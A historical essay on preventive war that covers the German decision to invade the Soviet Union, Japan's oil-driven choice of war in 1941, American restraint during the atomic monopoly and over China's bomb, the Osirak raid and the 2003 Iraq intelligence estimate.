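Megargee finds that most German generals saw the Soviet Union as a long-term threat to Germany's existence, though they also thought it weak. Together, these beliefs supported preventive war, and Hitler used both when he spoke to his commanders in January 1941. He said that Russia had to be beaten in any case, and that it was better to do it while its army was poorly led and poorly armed. He also hoped that a Soviet defeat would leave Britain with no prospect of an ally on the continent.

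But Hitler had other aims, which he would have held even if the Soviet Union had been declining. He meant to take land for German settlers and food for German cities, and in March 1941 he told his senior officers that this would be a war of extermination. Most historians treat the fear of Soviet growth as one motive among several and put Hitler's ideology first. The political scientist Dale Copeland, who also reads 1914 as a preventive war, gives that fear more weight.

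Historians are much more united in rejecting the claim that the invasion was preemptive, meaning that it forestalled an imminent Soviet attack. The German government made this claim on the day it invaded, and Viktor Suvorov, a defector from Soviet military intelligence, revived it in the 1980s. The best evidence for it is a proposal that Soviet commanders drew up in May 1941 to strike the German forces massing on the border. But the commanders were reacting to that build-up, and there is no good evidence that Stalin, who was still sending Germany grain and raw materials, approved the proposal.

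The German record is even harder to reconcile with the claim. Planning began in July 1940. Erich Marcks, the general who drafted the first detailed plan, assumed that the Russians would not attack, though he thought it would help Germany if they did. His colleagues thought the Red Army could not even counterattack effectively. Barbarossa's planners did not believe they were about to be invaded, whatever Stalin may have intended for later years.

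### Japan's oil and its fleet

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had allied itself with Germany and Italy in 1940. In July 1941 it occupied southern French Indochina, from which it could threaten British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) recounts that President Roosevelt meant to let some oil sales continue and tighten the "noose" now and then. But officials under Dean Acheson at the State Department refused every request for a licence, so sales stopped. Roosevelt found this out in August and did not reverse it.

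*Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024) reports that in 1940 Japan bought 76.7 per cent of its imported oil from the United States and 14.6 per cent from the Dutch East Indies, both of which later stopped selling to it. Japan's reserves would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less in a major war. But on 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, head of the government's Planning Board, warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July even with strict limits on civilian use.

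Seizing the Dutch oilfields would help only slowly. In late October, Suzuki gave the leadership a forecast that survives in *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a history that former Japanese officers compiled for the US Army after the war. The table below gives his figures in millions of tons, except for the oil used, which is calculated from the other columns.

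| Year of war | Stock at start | Oil from captured fields | Oil used | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

If war began in December and everything went to plan, Japan was forecast to have enough oil left for eleven days at the end of the second year. If Japan waited until March, Suzuki said, it would run short by the middle of the second year and have to stop fighting.

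Japan also expected its naval position to worsen. In late 1941 its fleet had 70 per cent of the American fleet's tonnage, and in the Pacific it had ten aircraft carriers to America's three. But Congress had voted in 1940 to enlarge the US Navy by 70 per cent, with 18 new carriers. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall to 65 per cent of American tonnage in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

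The window was therefore closing, and if anything faster than the Japanese thought. In 1941 Japan built more than twice as many combat aircraft as the United States, but in 1944 the United States built 37,500 to Japan's 8,300. Japan had done much to create the danger, though, since its advance into Indochina had provoked the embargo. The embargo came within weeks of the advance and completely surprised the Japanese government and high command.

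### The forecasts of defeat

Several groups of Japanese officials and officers predicted that Japan would lose any war with the United States. The Total War Research Institute, which the government had set up in 1940 to study national policy, reached that conclusion in late August 1941, and army intelligence and the War Ministry had reached similar estimates, according to Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), an essay on a history blog. The institute formally presented its report to senior officials, but it had no role in advising the cabinet.

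The army had also commissioned its own economists. Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru led the War Ministry's War Economy Research Section, which included leading scholars such as Hiromi Arisawa and Ichiro Nakayama. It found that Britain and the United States together had ample capacity for a long war, and that their main weak point was Britain's dependence on shipping. The section produced two volumes on the Allies. For years historians knew only the first, which had turned up among Arisawa's books after his death. *On Report on Allied Economic Capacity for War* (Makino, 2015) describes the second, which Makino had bought from a second-hand bookseller the year before.

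Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto commanded the fleet and planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1940 he told Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", but had no confidence in a war of two or three years. About two months before the attack he wrote that the Americans would never stop fighting while Japan was winning, and that Japan must not start a war with so little chance of success. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, passed on Yamamoto's view at a staff conference in October, according to Friar Musings' *October 1941* (2026). At the same meeting Admiral Fukudome warned that if the war went into a third year, Japan would have no merchant shipping left.

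### What the conferences decided

Japan's leaders settled the question at liaison conferences, where senior ministers met the heads of the army and navy, and then presented their decisions to the emperor at imperial conferences. The records of these meetings show that they had accepted much of the bad news. After a week of study in late October, they agreed that no decisive operation could force the United States to submit and that they had to prepare for a long war. *Appendix No 2* to the officers' history records these conclusions. On 1 November the navy minister, Shigetaro Shimada, said Japan had a very good chance in the early operations, but he was doubtful about a third year.

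The conference also considered waiting until March 1942. Delay had a possible diplomatic advantage, since by then the fighting in Europe might have weakened both Britain and the Soviet Union. But the military arguments all favoured haste. Allied air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by over 10 per cent in two months, about 4,000 more soldiers were arriving in the Philippines and Malaya each month, and new airfields would be ready early in the new year. The conference chose early December at the latest.

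On 5 November the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, told the imperial conference that Japan would conquer the Philippines in 53 days, Malaya in 100 and the Dutch East Indies in 150. This part of the forecast was good except for the Philippines, which held out far longer, until May 1942. Singapore fell after 70 days, and the Dutch surrendered Java after about 90.

Nobody had a comparable plan for what came next. In a paper for the conference of 6 September, the military leaders admitted that an American surrender was close to impossible. They hoped that Japan could seize a ring of territory, live off its resources and inflict such heavy losses on the Americans at every island that public opinion in the United States would turn against the war. Yoshimichi Hara, who put questions on the emperor's behalf, told the final conference on 1 December that Japan would undoubtedly win at first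 but that a long war would be extremely difficult. He consented because he saw no alternative.

### A rational gamble?

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument Record sets out, thinks Japan's decision to go to war was rational in the usual sense that its leaders compared their options and chose the one that best served their aims. He describes a long, agonised debate between "two repugnant alternatives", fighting a war that Japan would probably lose or accepting American terms and giving up most of its conquests. If war was coming anyway, it was better to fight with a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one than with a fleet 30 per cent its size.

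The leaders had a further reason to distrust a settlement. In their September paper they argued that if Japan made concessions to buy peace, a stronger United States would later "demand more and more". This is the commitment problem in almost the form that Fearon gave it. Washington could have promised to sell oil, but it could not have bound itself to keep selling it, and Japan had just seen how suddenly sales could stop. (Karl Mueller has compared Japan's position in 1941 with that of a state losing a race for AI.)

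This account explains the timing well, but it makes the decision look more careful than it was. Japan's leaders considered fighting Britain and the Netherlands without fighting the United States, but ruled it out. Their military reasons were sound, since the American bases in the Philippines lay on the flank of any advance south. But they gave little thought to American politics. That August the House of Representatives had extended military conscription by a single vote, and Roosevelt did not know how he would persuade Congress to go to war for European colonies, a problem that Japan removed by attacking Hawaii.

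The army and navy also avoided the main question, which was whether Japan could beat the United States. The army left that judgment to the navy, and the admirals would not say outright that Japan couldn't. *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of the historian Eri Hotta's book on the decision, describes a system so complicated that nobody felt responsible for starting the war.

### A gamble to avoid a loss?

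Another explanation draws on prospect theory, the psychological theory behind the idea that states in decline take larger risks. It holds that people judge gains and losses against a reference point, usually what they already have. In a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 92 per cent of people preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble loses 3,200 on average.

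Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, tested this idea on transcripts of the Japanese leaders' discussions and concluded that loss aversion led them to choose war. Such transcripts leave out much of the bargaining inside the army and navy. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, focuses on the army and argues that, after everything that had happened since it seized Manchuria in 1931, it could not accept the central American demand that it withdraw from China.

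The two explanations are hard to separate, because any gamble looks rational if the leaders valued their empire highly enough. But they differ on how leaders would judge a settlement. Leaders who care only about where the country ends up should judge it by the position it would leave Japan in. On 26 November the United States demanded that Japan leave China and Indochina. The foreign minister told the final conference that he thought this included Manchuria but wasn't sure. If it did not, the terms would have put Japan roughly where it had been in early 1937, when nobody in Tokyo thought the country was ruined. Yet Hara judged the terms by what Japan would have to give back, counting from the war of 1894 onwards. Nagano argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted and so had to fight. Both were reasoning from a reference point, much as prospect theory predicts.

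Kobayashi goes too far in calling the decision inevitable. In November the Japanese government was still willing to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina in return for oil and a free hand in China, so it could accept some losses. Its calculations about oil and ships determined the date. Loss aversion best explains why the leaders would not consider leaving China, and the closing window explains why, once they had ruled that out, they attacked in December instead of waiting.

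### Where Japan's estimates failed

Many Japanese officers thought Americans were too soft and divided for a long war. Rear Admiral Tasuku Nakazawa called them a nation of immigrants who treated war as a sport and would lose heart after one severe blow. Others were less sure, and the September paper described a change in American opinion only as something that "we cannot exclude". American isolationism was real, but it was strong because the country was at peace. Japan's hope of a settlement depended on that isolationism, which its own attack on Pearl Harbor ended in a day.

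Japan also made one serious material mistake, which was to underestimate its shipping losses. In October the military forecast that it would lose 800,000 to a million tons of merchant shipping a year, or up to 250,000 a quarter. Okazaki and Okubo show that American forces sank 300,000 to 400,000 tons of cargo ships a quarter in the second half of 1942, and over 600,000 a quarter by the third quarter of 1943. Fukudome's warning about shipping had been closer to the truth than the figure the leaders used. The navy had prepared for a major fleet battle, not for escorting tankers. One of its officers, Atsushi Oi, had pointed out before the war that capturing oil and getting it home were different problems, but he persuaded few colleagues.

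Japan's hopes also depended on Germany's estimates. Japanese leaders reasoned that if Germany beat Britain and the Soviet Union, the Americans might see no point in fighting on alone. In late October, the Japanese leaders concluded that Germany would probably win the war in Russia, although they expected the Soviets to keep resisting. On 5 December, two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Red Army counterattacked outside Moscow with reserves that German intelligence had not believed existed.

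## The American atomic monopoly and the Chinese bomb, 1945 to 1964

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its leaders thought the Soviet Union was hostile and knew it would eventually build a bomb too. A large but temporary lead should tempt a state into preventive war, but the United States did not attack. In the early 1960s it faced a similar choice over China, and two presidents considered destroying China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb.

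Moral objections account for some of this restraint. But unlike the German generals in 1941, American planners also did not expect to win quickly.

### A small stockpile and a wrong forecast

The American lead was smaller than it looked from outside. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists only 13 bombs for 1947 and 50 for 1948. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers but equally steep growth.

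| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that it had no assembled bombs, only parts. A team of about forty men needed about two days to assemble one, and in 1948 the air force had only about thirty aircraft that could carry one. The government kept this so secret that most people who wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with the bomb did not know how few there were.

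Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought it might take the Soviets twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw American war research, had predicted three or four. By the summer of 1948, intelligence analysts had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" one, in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The CIA last repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, blames the mistake partly on analysts' focus on Soviet intentions, which led them to neglect the nuclear programme.

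On 9 September, the director of the CIA brought Truman a report about unusual radioactivity over the northern Pacific (Burr 2019). The first explanation listed in the report was "an atomic explosion on the continent of Asia". Officials who had expected the American monopoly to last until 1953 had seen little need to decide quickly whether to use it, and the monopoly had already ended when they learned they were wrong.

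### Calls for war or an ultimatum

Many American officers had thought about preventive war since 1945. The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea was widespread in postwar planning, but that military leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. Groves wrote more openly in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the capacity of any country outside its firm alliances to make atomic weapons. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze their cities if they refused.

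The philosopher Bertrand Russell was a surprising advocate, since he had gone to prison for opposing the First World War and later became a leader of the campaign for nuclear disarmament. He believed that only a world government could prevent an eventual nuclear war, and that the West should use its atomic monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting one. In May 1948 he wrote to an American acquaintance, Walter Marseille, that a war would probably leave western Europe in ruins, but "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while". He thought it would be far better to wait, however, if waiting made western Europe defensible. In November, newspapers reported that he had told an audience at Westminster School that the West must either submit to Russia or fight it before it had the bomb.

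Russell later contradicted himself about whether he had supported preventive war. In 1953 he called the story a Communist invention, but in 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that it was entirely true. He explained that he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Ray Perkins, a philosopher who has studied Russell's writings of the period, concludes that he recommended a conditional threat and not an attack. That is a fair account of what Russell wanted, but he also told Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, which brought his position close to recommending one.

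John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and an adviser to the American weapons programme, clearly favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. An article in *Life* magazine, published after his death in 1957, quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark is second-hand, but it fits what his colleagues remembered of his views.

Two officials publicly argued for preventive war in 1950, after the Soviet test and during the first months of the Korean War. On 25 August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", which would make Americans "the first aggressors for peace". The State Department disowned the speech the next day, and Truman rebuked him. A week later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War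 College, told a newspaper, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." He said he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. The air force suspended him.

The American military had already studied a much larger attack than the one Anderson boasted of, and had reached a different conclusion.

### What seventy ruined cities would achieve

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how badly an atomic offensive would hurt the Soviet Union. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. The war plan at the time, Trojan, began with atomic attacks on 70 cities over about thirty days. It called for 133 bombs, more than twice as many as the Department of Energy lists in the American stockpile for 1948.

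Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) were instructed to assume that every bomb would reach its target. Even so, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* estimated that the attacks would cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 per cent, and that the Soviets could repair much of the damage. They would kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, in cities with a combined population of 28 million. Oil refining would suffer worst, and aviation fuel would soon run short.

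But the committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender. It thought the attack would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers and "increase their will to fight". The bombing would not seriously slow the Soviet army's first advance into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though the army would weaken later as its fuel and equipment ran out. The prediction that the Soviet Union would not surrender was plausible because it had recently won the war against Germany despite losing about 27 million people, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths from the bombing.

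The Harmon report still called the advantages of using the bomb early in a war "transcending", because nothing else could do so much damage so fast. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the findings but noted that the judgments about Soviet morale were only informed opinion. According to the historian David Holloway, the next emergency war plan, Offtackle, included the assumption that atomic bombing alone would not defeat the Soviet Union.

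In terms of Fearon's model, the report lowered the estimated chance that an immediate attack would win the war and raised its estimated cost. Only the United States had the atomic bomb, but its own officers expected a long war to follow an atomic attack.

### Truman's advisers choose to rearm

The Soviet test and the Communist victory in China led Truman to order a review of strategy. A group led by Paul Nitze, head of policy planning at the State Department, wrote *NSC 68* for the National Security Council in April 1950. *NSC 68* accepted most of the premises of a preventive war. It held that the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world, that American strength was declining by comparison, and that a dangerous moment was near. It cited a CIA estimate that the Soviets would have 10 to 20 bombs by the middle of 1950 and 200 by the middle of 1954, and warned that by then a surprise attack might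 do the United States decisive damage.

NSC-68 acknowledged a powerful argument for preventive war, that only a war might make the free world mobilise its strength, but it rejected such a war. NSC-68 argued that an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin capitulate and that Soviet troops could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. A long struggle would follow in which western Europe might be crippled for good. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive", and a decent international order would be hard to build afterwards. The paper did leave room for preemption. It called for American forces to be ready to hit back as soon as the Soviets attacked and, if possible, "before the Soviet blow is actually delivered".

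NSC 68 recommended a rapid military build-up instead of preventive war, so that the year of danger would be "pushed into the future". The United States could afford this. Its economy was almost four times as large as the Soviet one, and it spent only 6 per cent of its national product on its armed forces, against 14 per cent in the Soviet Union. A declining state can try to stop its decline instead of attacking its rival, but Japan in 1941 had no comparable spare resources. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Congress roughly tripled the defence budget.

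### Eisenhower's doubts

The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953. President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviets indefinitely might cost so much that it would lead to war or to dictatorship at home. On 8 September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that in those circumstances Americans might have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

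In the spring of 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider "deliberately precipitating war with the USSR in the near future", before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this was "contrary to every principle upon which our Nation had been founded".

Eisenhower sided with Ridgway. In June 1954 he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. In August he told reporters that he would not even listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. The basic statement of national security policy, drafted that December and adopted in January 1955, committed the United States and its allies to "reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". Eisenhower did not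 reject preemption, however, and still expected to strike first if he became sure that a Soviet attack was coming.

### Why the United States held back

George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) asks why the United States did not use its lead to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The simplest explanation, that it had too few bombs, fits 1947, when it had perhaps a dozen and none were assembled. The explanation is weak for 1954, when the United States had 1,703 by the Department of Energy's count and the Soviet Union had about 150 by later estimates. The early shortage was also partly a choice, since a government that meant to fight in 1948 would have built bombs faster.

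Fear for western Europe was a reason not to attack the Soviet Union throughout the period. The Soviet army was much larger than the Western forces facing it, and for years American plans assumed that most of the continent would fall at the start of a war. The Soviet Union could therefore have retaliated against an American attack without nuclear weapons, long before it had a second-strike capability. An attack would also have sacrificed the allies the United States was trying to protect.

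Officials had reasons to voice moral objections to preventive war in public, but *NSC 68* and Ridgway's papers raised them in secret, where they won no public approval. These officials objected only to starting a war, and the same government planned to destroy 70 cities if one came. Polls also found only a small minority in favour of attacking the Soviet Union, and Matthews and Anderson both got into trouble within days of speaking out in favour of it.

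The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that senior American officials had taken preventive war more seriously than earlier accounts suggested. He also argued that the shifting nuclear balance affected policy short of war. The United States was cautious in 1950 and 1951 because its build-up had barely begun, and it took a tougher line once its forces had grown. So even after the Soviet test, waiting improved the American position for several years, which removed much of the pressure to act quickly that leaders in Berlin and Tokyo had felt.

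The danger to Europe and the expectation of a long war are probably enough to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1950. By 1954 American bombers could have done far more damage, and Eisenhower's question about what to do with a ruined Soviet Union mattered more. But his letter to Dulles suggests that restraint was not certain.

### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

China looked like an easier target. Mao Zedong had decided to build a bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. The Soviet Union assisted at first and then withdrew its help. By the early 1960s China had only a handful of nuclear sites, no way to strike the United States and no reliable ally.

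The fullest account of the American response is Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president regarded a nuclear China as "intolerable". William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, remembered Kennedy musing that an "anonymous airplane" might take out the Chinese facilities, since China had only a couple.

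His officials feared that China might become more aggressive towards its neighbours, expecting the Americans to be afraid to intervene. They also feared that other Asian governments might move closer to Beijing, and that India, Japan and others might want bombs of their own. In 1961 one State Department official proposed helping India to test a bomb first, but the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, called this "a jungle path from which I see no exit".

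Kennedy wanted the Soviet Union involved. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of ways to coerce China, from propaganda and blockade to air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon, but advised that open force was "unrealistic" if the United States acted alone. They thought China might give in quickly instead of escalating if the Soviet Union approved. That July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that nuclear weapons would make the Chinese "more restrained" because the countries without them shouted loudest.

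Historians disagree about how seriously Kennedy considered a strike on China's nuclear program. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as talk, and Lawrence Freedman doubts that Kennedy had a definite strike in mind. Burr and Richelson show that the discussions led to real planning, including a request to the Joint Chiefs for an air attack plan and spy flights over the suspected reactor at Baotou. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men to Baotou without losing the planes. He had approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba two years earlier and did not want another plan that relied on optimistic assumptions.

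The Joint Chiefs' plan for a conventional attack on China's nuclear facilities, finished in December, needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. The columnist Stewart Alsop, who had good sources in the White House, had told his readers that year that a "few rather small bangs" would be enough.

### Robert Johnson's studies

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, wrote the first careful study of how dangerous a nuclear China would be. It ran to more than 200 pages, and he produced a shorter version in October 1963. He concluded that the Chinese wanted a bomb mainly to deter attack. He reasoned that Beijing would have good reason to remain cautious, because the United States could devastate China and China could do nothing comparable in return. He did expect China to gain some political influence in Asia.

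In April 1964 he examined the case for an attack. He considered American bombing, a Taiwanese air raid, agents inside China and a parachute drop of about 100 Taiwanese saboteurs. Success would remove one reason for India and Japan to seek the bomb. But the Americans might not know where all the sites were, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Even a successful attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would have rebuilt underground with better air defences. He thought the threat too small to justify such risks, except possibly if the attack were part of a response to major Chinese aggression.

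The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives these studies too much credit. Rusk liked the first one, and a member of Bundy's staff thought it removed much of the incentive to attack. But Bundy complained that a later summary understated the problem. President Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, had other reasons not to attack. He was running for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

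On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it was better to let China test a bomb than to launch an unprovoked attack alone. They would reconsider if the United States and China were already fighting, or if the Soviets would join the attack. Johnson approved. Ten days later, Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

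### What an attack would have hit

American intelligence had badly misjudged the Chinese programme. Every other nuclear power had used plutonium in its first bomb, so analysts assumed that China would too, and they identified Baotou as the site of its plutonium reactor. In August 1964 they predicted that China would not test until after the end of the year, because that reactor could not have produced enough plutonium by then. Baotou had no such reactor, and the bomb used uranium that China had enriched at Lanzhou. The Lanzhou plant had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, although Robert Johnson had described it, on the evidence he had, as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable".

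Baotou processed uranium for the programme, so destroying it would have done some harm. Robert Johnson had thought a raid on Baotou alone might be manageable, but that adding Lanzhou would require nearly simultaneous attacks and make the operation harder. A raid limited to Baotou in 1964 could therefore have started a conflict with China and left Lanzhou, the source of its first bomb, untouched.

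### What China did with the bomb

On the day of its test, China announced that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. In the years that followed, it did not use the bomb as cover to invade its neighbours. Burr and Richelson judge that the cautious forecasts from the State Department and the CIA proved far more accurate than Kennedy's and Bundy's, and that an attack would have done much more harm than good.

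Some of the fears were better founded. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly because of its rivalry with China, though Japan remained an American ally and built no bomb. China also still fought its neighbors after it had the bomb. Its troops clashed with Soviet forces on the border in 1969, and it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but both times it used conventional weapons and stopped well short of a general war.

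Officials also expected China's arsenal to grow faster than it did. In 1965 Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, and his officers proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage, because naval intelligence thought China was only a few years from having one. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

By then the United States and China were working together against the Soviet Union. In 1963, a few State Department specialists had suggested that a small Chinese arsenal might help restrain the Soviet Union without threatening the United States. In August 1969, while Soviet and Chinese troops were still fighting on their border, the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear sites. President Nixon had concluded that China's nuclear potential called for a new approach, and he went to Beijing in 1972.

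## Attacks on suspected weapons programmes in Iraq and Iran

In 1964 the United States decided to let China build a bomb. Israel faced a similar choice over Iraq in 1981 and bombed its reactor. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026, partly to keep it from building a nuclear weapon. The attackers in Iraq and Iran were much stronger than their opponents and destroyed most of the targets they could find, but they knew far less about what their opponents were building, and bombing tended to make that harder to find out.

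### The raid on Osirak

Iraq had bought the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, from France. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, was convinced that Saddam Hussein wanted it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons, and Israel had already tried to stop the project through diplomacy, sabotage and assassination. Begin believed he had little time left, because bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material over the city. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor and returned safely. Iraq never rebuilt it.

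The raid's effect on Iraq's chances of getting a bomb is less clear. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one because of it. Having lost the reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult. The programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

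The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* says she found the raid "counterproductive", which is stronger than her own description of its effects as mixed. Others consider the raid a clear success. An opinion article in HuffPost says it proves that force can stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and asks why states don't use force more often. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary in 1991, thanked the Israelis for making his job easier in the Gulf War.

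Supporters of the raid can argue that a working reactor might have given Iraq plutonium sooner than enrichment gave it uranium. But French technicians and international inspectors would have been at Osirak, and Iraq could not easily have taken plutonium without being noticed. The raid led Iraq to replace a programme that foreigners could watch with one that they couldn't. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns of this effect and adds that an attack can give the attacker a false sense of security. There are few cases to compare because states have rarely bombed nuclear facilities, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In one of those cases, Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

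### The 2002 estimate and what searchers found

After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden most of its nuclear programme from American intelligence. Analysts did not want to be fooled again. After inspectors left Iraq in 1998, analysts tended to read a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies gave Congress a National Intelligence Estimate of Iraq's weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and questioned captured officials. The group, whose last leader was the former inspector Charles Duelfer, published its main report in 2004.

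| Weapons | October 2002 estimate | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade | Iraq ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical | Iraq was producing agents again and probably held 100 to 500 tons | Iraq destroyed its hidden stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
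| Biological | Iraq had an active programme, larger than before 1991, with mobile laboratories | Iraq gave up the programme in the mid-1990s and had no mobile laboratories |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that broke the UN range limit and was hiding up to a few dozen older Scud types | Iraq was building missiles that broke the limit but had no Scuds |

The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with part of the estimate, seeing no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme. Experts at the Department of Energy doubted that some aluminium tubes, a central piece of evidence, were meant for enriching uranium. The majority expected Iraq to have a bomb between 2007 and 2009 unless it got nuclear material from abroad, but had only moderate confidence in this forecast. In Fearon's terms, the majority greatly overestimated the coming power shift, but even its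 forecast left several years to learn more.

President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for a smoking gun that might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". His administration called this policy preemption, but nobody claimed that Iraq was about to attack, so the war was preventive. Friedman's *War and Chance* counts the war in Iraq among recent cases in which experts and officials misjudged the odds. They overestimated the chance that Saddam was pursuing weapons of mass destruction and underestimated the dangers of removing him.

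The Survey Group concluded that Saddam hoped to revive his weapons programmes once the UN lifted its sanctions, and defenders of the war have relied on that finding. It shows that he had not lost interest, but also that sanctions and inspections had worked for twelve years. The group thought he had stayed vague about his weapons partly because he wanted Iran to fear them.

### Attacking on suspicion

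Fearon's model assumes that both sides know how far power will shift. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, assume instead that a rival may or may not be able to see a government's decision to arm, an assumption closer to the Iraqi case. They point out that most large and rapid power shifts come from such decisions.

If a rival could see everything a government did, starting a nuclear programme would invite a preventive attack before the programme was finished, so the government would not start one and there would be no war. Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that a preventive war over this kind of power shift therefore requires uncertainty about whether the other side is arming. If a programme might escape notice, a government may be tempted to keep it secret until the weapon is complete. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, because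 promising to wait for proof would make a secret programme safe.

A simplified calculation shows how little evidence may be enough to make an attack worthwhile. Suppose a state would lose half of what is in dispute with its rival if the rival had a secret programme. The state could certainly stop the programme by attacking, but would lose a tenth of what is in dispute in the process. Attacking is then worthwhile if the state sees more than a one-in-five chance that the programme exists (0.1 divided by 0.5). If states attacked at just that level of suspicion, and judged the odds correctly, four out of five attacks would hit a country with no programme. If they expected to lose only half as much by attacking, a one-in-ten chance would be enough, and nine out of ten attacks would be mistakes.

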